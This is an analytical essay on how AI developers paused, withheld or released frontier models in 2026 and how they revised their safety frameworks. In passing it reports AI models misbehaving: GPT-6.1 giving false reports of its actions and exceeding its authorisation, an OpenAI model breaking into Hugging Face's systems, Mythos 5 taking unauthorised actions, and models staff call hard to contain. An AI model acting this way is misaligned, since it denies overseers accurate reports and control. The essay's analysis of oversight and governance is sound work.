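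OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, between five and nine weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. The case for releasing it depends on how strong the evidence is that it no longer had its predecessor's faults. The most useful evidence would come from giving both models the same tasks, including some that OpenAI had not used in training, and comparing each model's account of its work with logs of what it did. A lower rate of false reports, confirmed by the logs, would be reassuring, but much less so if OpenAI had changed the pass mark or GPT-6.2 had only become better at recognizing when it was being tested.

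### What a limited release can achieve

Anthropic limited access to the whole of Mythos Preview. OpenAI released Astra widely but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to those abilities, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Limiting access to the whole model is simpler and safer than limiting one ability, because the developer doesn't have to separate a dangerous ability from the useful ones. But it keeps the model from people who want help with accounting or chemistry homework. Limiting only the dangerous ability lets those people use the model, but the developer then has to rely on its classifiers to detect that ability's use in every form. OpenAI expected this approach to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long term.

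The best argument for either approach is that hacking skill helps defenders too. If the people who maintain widely used software get the model first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. OpenAI was already telling the people responsible for the software about the two flaws that Astra had found during testing.

This advantage doesn't last, because a competitor may soon sell something similar. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Defenders also need time to install fixes, which can take much longer than finding the flaws. A limited release works best when the developer uses the time to get the flaws fixed, rather than just waiting before selling the model to everyone.

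Each additional organisation with access gives attackers another place where they could steal a login. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one doing so would be 39%. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the group small, but a small group will tend to consist of large companies they already know, while volunteers who maintain important software may need the model more.

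### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed the pause in the same week that OpenAI announced it had cleared Astra.

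On 30 November, Amodei described several further steps:

- **Launches.** Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. This pushed back some launches.
- **Internal use.** It had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
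- **Training.** It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **Research.** As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei did not name the models whose launches Anthropic had paused, referring only to "new frontier models" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. They may have been among the delayed models, or Anthropic may have started the pause after releasing them.

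Several news reports treated the pause in launches and the training delay as one event. Johnson describes a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, but the six weeks apply to the start of training for a later one. The pause in launches had no stated end date and was to last until the classifiers improved. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay doesn't affect models Anthropic already sells.

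If Anthropic had named the model, the pause would have been much easier to check, because outsiders could have noted the model's release date and asked what had improved in the meantime. Without the name, Anthropic can get credit for a pause whose length nobody else can measure. The company may have good reasons not to announce a product early, but it could disclose the details once the model is out.

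### How much the training delay matters

Anthropic wanted the six-week pause in pretraining mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and said that American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

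Lifland thinks the delay will do little to slow dangerous AI. In his group's model, it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

Delaying a training run by six weeks can set a company back by only a few days, because research continues during the delay. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's own example of ordinary progress. A run that starts six weeks later can then use methods that are about 14% more efficient. The new model arrives later but is somewhat better than it would have been. Staff can also use the computing power for other work during the delay.

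Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, so its effects accumulate. It also delays when each new model starts helping to build the next, whereas a late training run mostly doesn't.

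All these estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and they measure only the delay to AI progress. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

The commercial cost is unclear so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or even to help the company's reputation. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

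Moving staff is a clearer sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company can't easily make up the lost work later. Anthropic can verify the move from its own staff records, and METR's employees in Anthropic's offices could do the same if Anthropic let them see those records.

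Some readers were suspicious of the announcement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the "delay" would be part of the normal cycle. Another commenter argued that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Both could be right, and comparing Anthropic's earlier plans for the run with what it did would show whether the delay was real.

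*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a broader criticism of Amodei's strategy, which is to lead the industry and set an example that competitors feel pressure to copy. Mowshowitz thinks this also encourages them to race, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. The November steps fit this description fairly well. They go beyond what the company had promised, but the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

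### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to assess the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The law would also impose his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

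The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The export-control order against Anthropic's own models in June may be one reason he cares about that. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted.

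The main weakness of voluntary delays is that a company that waits can lose ground to one that doesn't, and a law would help with this. It would also cover companies' internal use of models, which most current release rules do little to limit. States could go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Written thresholds and judgement

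Only one of these decisions clearly followed a written threshold:

| Case | What prompted it | Basis for the decision | What the developer held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | Hacking ability | Judgement | General release | A safer version in June |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer | The Hugging Face incident | Judgement | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training resumed under stricter controls |
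| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Two incidents reported in July | Judgement | Several weeks of training on unreleased models | Anthropic disclosed the pause around 1 September |
| Astra, August | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability | Written threshold | Internal work that didn't meet the new controls, and the launch | Release on 3 September, with limits on hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | False reports of its actions and exceeding its authorisation | Judgement | The whole release | GPT-6.2 in November |
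| Anthropic's launches, autumn | Classifiers too weak for more capable models | Judgement | General release of models it didn't name | Pause to last until the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's internal deployment, announced in November | Unfinished testing and controls | Judgement | Full internal use of a model it didn't name | Limited use during further testing |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November | A wish for better security and alignment | Judgement | The start of training | Planned for January, or later |

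Of the other cases, Anthropic's pause in launches comes closest to following a rule. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic has committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But Amodei said the classifiers fell short of what the company believed more capable models needed, and did not say they had fallen below ASL-3.

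The training delay also went further than the policy required. Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it met the automated-research threshold. Its plan for that threshold includes ambitious security work, but doesn't require postponing training until that work is finished.

Thresholds are still useful, despite the results in the table. OpenAI's threshold specified a level of hacking ability before Astra existed, and called for action when the company was still uncertain. Outsiders could also check the evidence that OpenAI published on 1 September against its definition of Critical, which they can't do with a statement like "didn't quite meet the bar".

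Anthropic and OpenAI used their own judgement where their frameworks left gaps. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI has no published maximum for false reports. If the companies had followed only their thresholds, they might have sold Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1.

A company that can hold back a model without a rule requiring it can also release the next one without explaining why it was different. The cases so far are weak tests of companies' willingness to hold back a model. Mythos Preview stayed off the general market for about two months, and Astra was released within four weeks of the first warning. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it still had a very recent model to sell. Neither company has yet shown that it would give up its best model for a year while competitors kept releasing theirs.

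### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it. On 24 November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes the report as saying that many employees no longer believed powerful internal models could be safely released.

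*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its two dozen sources said the most advanced systems had become increasingly difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control, even in internal testing. Two dozen sources are enough to show that this view isn't confined to a few people, but not how common it is at either company.

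Faisal lists three options that staff were debating: keep future frontier models for internal use, offer outsiders narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models. Keeping the models for internal use is a strange solution if the sources are right about containment, because it protects the public from malicious customers but leaves the models where containment is failing.

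Keeping a model internal could be worse than releasing it in some ways. An internal model may be able to access the company's code, its security systems and the training of its successor. At the time of the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's research systems had weaker safeguards than its public products. Independent researchers also couldn't study the model, while the company would continue to gain an advantage from it.

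A company could let people benefit from a powerful model without giving them unrestricted access by offering narrower products, such as a service that only repairs security flaws in a customer's code. But the full model would still exist inside the company, which would still have to guard against the model being stolen or making mistakes.

Stopping training deals with the danger more directly, but only for models that don't exist yet. Competition also makes it the hardest option to take. Six days after the Axios report, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that he believed people could build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but did not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

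OpenAI accepted in September that unauthorised actions are a danger during internal development as well as after release, and that developers must be willing to slow down when protections are inadequate. It still went on to train and release more capable models. Its staff may reasonably disagree with its leaders about whether the protections have kept up.

Some of the measures from 2026 address internal use. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools inside the company, and Anthropic limited one model's internal use until the company had better controls. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only research that makes future models more capable, so staff could presumably still use a new model for other coding or for safety research from the first day, with access to many of the same systems.

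A company that withholds a model for safety reasons should therefore disclose whether its own staff are using it, for what kinds of work, and with what limits. Anthropic disclosed some of this for Model 2 in its August Risk Report, but said much less in November about the model whose internal use it had limited. The embedded METR team is better placed than the public to find out whether those limits worked.

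## When a developer changes its own framework

AI companies write the safety frameworks they follow. When a model gets close to a threshold, a company can add the required safeguards, hold the model back, or change the rule, and changing the rule is usually easiest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The changes don't need approval from a regulator or outside reviewer.

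A company can also have good reasons to change its rules. As Anthropic points out, language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023, and they can now browse the web, run code and act on their own. A framework that nobody could revise would soon cover the wrong dangers. Four questions help to separate a reasonable correction from a convenient one:

- When did the change come? A revision in a quiet period is easier to trust than one made the week before a launch.
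- Which way did it move? The company may now have to do more than before, or less.
- Did a pending model benefit? This means a model that would have needed more safeguards, more evidence or a delay under the old rule.
- Did the company publish its reasons, somewhere people would see them?

Revising a framework shortly before a release is weak evidence of a problem by itself, because companies release models so often. Mowshowitz, in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), puts the gap between releases at about two months. At that rate, a revision made on a random day has about a 13% chance (8 ÷ 60) of falling in the eight days before a release. A revision this close to a release is much more suspicious if it also loosens a rule that the next model would have had trouble meeting.

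### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes back to the beginning. These are the main changes since the first version:

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Arguments replace preset tests; testing at least every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Both |
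| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next safety level in advance | Both |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more implied promise to pause; new Risk Reports and safety roadmap | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Automated-research threshold refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than one reading of 3.0 |
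| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Both |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower automated-research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Both |

Most of the disputes have been about versions 2.2 and 3.0, but version 3.1, a smaller revision, also matters. It took effect in the same month that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be below the automated-research threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic says it had always meant the threshold to refer to doubled progress rather than doubled productivity. That is plausible, but doubled productivity would have been much easier to reach.

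Anthropic introduced version 3.3 of its framework less than three weeks before releasing Mythos 5. It said that it was much less clear that Mythos 5 fell below the novel-weapons threshold than it had been for earlier models. The new wording lowered the scale of damage required from far beyond COVID-19 to at least comparable, which makes the threshold easier to cross. It also specified that the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which may make the threshold harder to cross. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". A company that changes a threshold this close to a release could remove most of the suspicion by assessing the model against both wordings and publishing both results.

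### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders excluded from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

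Anthropic argued that the standard didn't need to cover these people. The biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. For the AI research threshold, the main danger is that a model sabotages work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

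The point about sabotage is convincing, but the one about biological weapons is weaker, because one thief can share a copy of the model's weights with everyone. A company also can't recall stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's own safeguards report for Opus 4 included attackers using a copy that someone else had stolen.

Feasibility was probably also a factor. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them. Karnofsky considered that unrealistic in the time the company had.

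The amendment does badly on three of the four questions. It came just before a launch, loosened a rule, and helped the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. It does better on the fourth, because Anthropic published its reasons and a marked-up copy of the policy, though it described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The extra risk was probably small. But if Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard, the amendment saved it from having to either delay Opus 4 or admit to breaking its own policy.

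### Whether Anthropic broke its promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, critics said it had broken this promise because it hadn't published a definition of ASL-4. They also pointed out that the promise included the tests that would give warning of an ASL-4 model.

Anthropic's side replied that the charge was false. The policy already specified the thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and the company had tested Opus 4 against both. CBRN-4 is a fair example, but AI R&D-4 is a poor one, because a model that crossed it would have needed only ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment.

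The two sides were partly using different meanings of "ASL". In the 2023 policy, it meant both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. Since October 2024, it has meant only the safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic had described some of the models that would need ASL-4, but had not described the safeguards in any detail. It had therefore met part of the promise as people understood it in 2023, but hardly any of it under its own newer definition. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

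However, Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise in version 2.1, 52 days before the release. It explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in neat levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. That reason is sensible, but in the summary on its policy page, Anthropic called the March changes minor and mentioned only the new commitment, not the promise it replaced, so many readers would have missed the change.

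The critics were right that Anthropic never did what it had promised in 2023. Whether it "broke" the promise depends on whether a company can release itself from one by updating a document. The policy's own rules clearly allow this, but people who had relied on the promise would reasonably expect Anthropic to have announced the change more prominently.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 made a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

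Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't keep the danger to the public low by being careful alone, because that danger depends on all the leading developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also falls behind and loses its ability to study the most capable models and to influence the rest of the industry. A promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

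The company also had more practical problems. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model was dangerous, and the US government had become more interested in competition and growth. The strongest safeguards were also unattainable. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that SL5, a security level meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

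Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have security that could withstand state attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed them. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The push for protection against jailbreaks had produced results, while planning for ASL-4 had led to vague improvements and plans that were unlikely to work.

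He also doubts that a pause by one company would have persuaded anyone. A company could spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. If it paused during that time, competitors might see an opportunity and politicians a false alarm. The argument is serious, but it assumes that a pause by a leading company wouldn't itself change what other people believe.

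Anthropic replaced the old promise with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that it grades itself against. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but wouldn't stop a release.

### How outsiders judged the rewrite

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it after considering the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would, by its own reasoning, have lost its influence. If it had kept the promise and then used an escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much danger its models added. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and offer something else, partly because they had already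 doubted that it would ever pause.

They still worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. They argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also said it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Neither promise would have required Anthropic to fall behind competitors, so the collective-action argument doesn't explain why it left them out.

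In the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company or work there. His main evidence is what employees said at the time. When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the sentence committing the company to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

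Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a company that knows people think its policy is firmer than it is, and benefits from that, is partly responsible for correcting them. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had made a binding promise.

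Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka agrees, and calls the old policy unworkable. Both think the company should still lose trust over the change. This seems right even if the new policy is better on its merits, which is the common reply. The merits determine whether Anthropic should have changed the policy, but not how much weight anyone should give its next promise.

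On the four questions, the rewrite does better than the insider amendment. Anthropic explained it at length, announced it prominently, and made it before any model had made it necessary. But the rewrite loosened the rules on pausing, which benefited the next major model, Mythos Preview. When Anthropic assessed that model within weeks, it no longer had to stay below the old AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that even the weaker Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold.

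### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy has always let it loosen its restrictions in response to reckless competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how the conditions for doing so have changed. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

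The 2026 rewrite reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with more modest ones and promises to do more only in certain situations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced these promises in an appendix on competitors. In the current version, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold:

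| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | To at least match their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
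| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is better, and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The framework does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Mowshowitz considers this the most likely situation and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The promise to match careful competitors also requires evidence about every one of them, and companies know little about each other's unreleased models. If four competitors all had strong safety measures, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

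As far as outsiders can tell, neither promise to delay currently applies, even though Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a clear lead. There is also little sign that every competitor could make a strong argument that its risks are contained.

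### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its own competitor clause on 15 April 2025. Under it, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's old one in that it applies only after a competitor's release, which outsiders can check. Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a competitor was about to pass a threshold.

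Critics thought the clause would encourage a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that the race was "speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the clause showed that competitive pressure influences OpenAI's decisions more than safety does. But the clause is at least honest in letting readers know in advance when OpenAI might lower its standards.

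Google DeepMind has a similar condition. In its February 2025 framework, it wrote that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them, and that whether it follows the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not specify what a competitor would have to do first.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. But the company stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. Fortune reported that experts disagreed about this change. One safety researcher thought it reasonable because such risks are hard to test for in advance. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for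 AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, whereas its previous limit was medium risk. The change was smaller than this sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards.

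A larger problem was that the update left open how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities, as AI Lab Watch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

### OpenAI's promised revision

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's reason was that models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023.

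OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its written framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been monitored this way. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only to models already recognised as dangerous could miss a model the company underestimates, so it makes sense to monitor every model above a general level of capability.

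OpenAI didn't use the rewrite to clear Astra, the model that had exposed the problem, though the timing of the announcement could have been a bad sign because the decision on whether to release Astra was imminent. On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold under the old definition, and linked to the April 2025 version of its framework, even though the result was inconvenient.

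By early December, more than three months after the promise, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes its safeguards at each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. This is useful, but it doesn't specify what would make OpenAI hold back its next model. Meanwhile, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its main public rules still come from a document it considers out of date.

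OpenAI has also moved closer to Anthropic's view of competition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that slowing AI development to a safe pace requires both collective action by the leading developers and government intervention. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that the companies will find it difficult to agree on one.

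### Whether flexible rules have worked better

Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. The best support for this conclusion came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. Under version 2.2, the equivalent finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had never fully defined, so the company would have had a very strong motive to keep finding that it fell just short. It could admit to meeting the 2026 threshold because doing so did not trigger an automatic pause.

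The announcement was an imperfect test of Anthropic's candour, because Anthropic made it in a prospectus, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to mislead investors. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in April and July, and its public estimate in August had made it seem further from the threshold than it was.

Anthropic has also kept some of its new commitments. By April it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. It published its second Risk Report in August, within the six-month limit. These are real achievements, but Anthropic gave up much less for them than it would by holding back a model.

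The roadmap's timing is a more serious problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027, and wanted most of its goals finished by then. It aimed to have world-class internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027 and broad security improvements by 1 July. It announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November 2026, before either deadline. Unfinished safeguards would have been a reason to stop under the old kind of rule, but the new one let Anthropic choose whether to slow down. It chose to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

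Mowshowitz, a sceptic, said in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. The steps Anthropic took in 2026 went beyond what its policy required, which counts in favour of trusting its judgement. They probably don't meet his standard, though, since the longest delay for which it announced a specific length was six weeks.

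OpenAI's experience is evidence that a strict rule can still be useful when a company doesn't fully follow it. OpenAI halted only some of its work on Astra, but within weeks it also introduced new controls and published an unwelcome finding. If the rule had required only a good argument, OpenAI might have done less, because nobody would have had to explain why the work was continuing.

A company can also stay free to revise its rules but make them slower to loosen than to tighten. It could apply stricter rules immediately but give 90 days' notice before weakening one, and judge any model already in testing under the old version. Under this approach, the insider amendment would not have applied to Opus 4. Version 3.0 would have taken effect in late May 2026 instead of February, and Mythos Preview would have come under the old policy. Anthropic would have had to show that the model couldn't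 fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or argue in writing that the risks from misalignment were acceptable. It published an analysis of those risks for Mythos Preview anyway, so waiting might have been very little burden.
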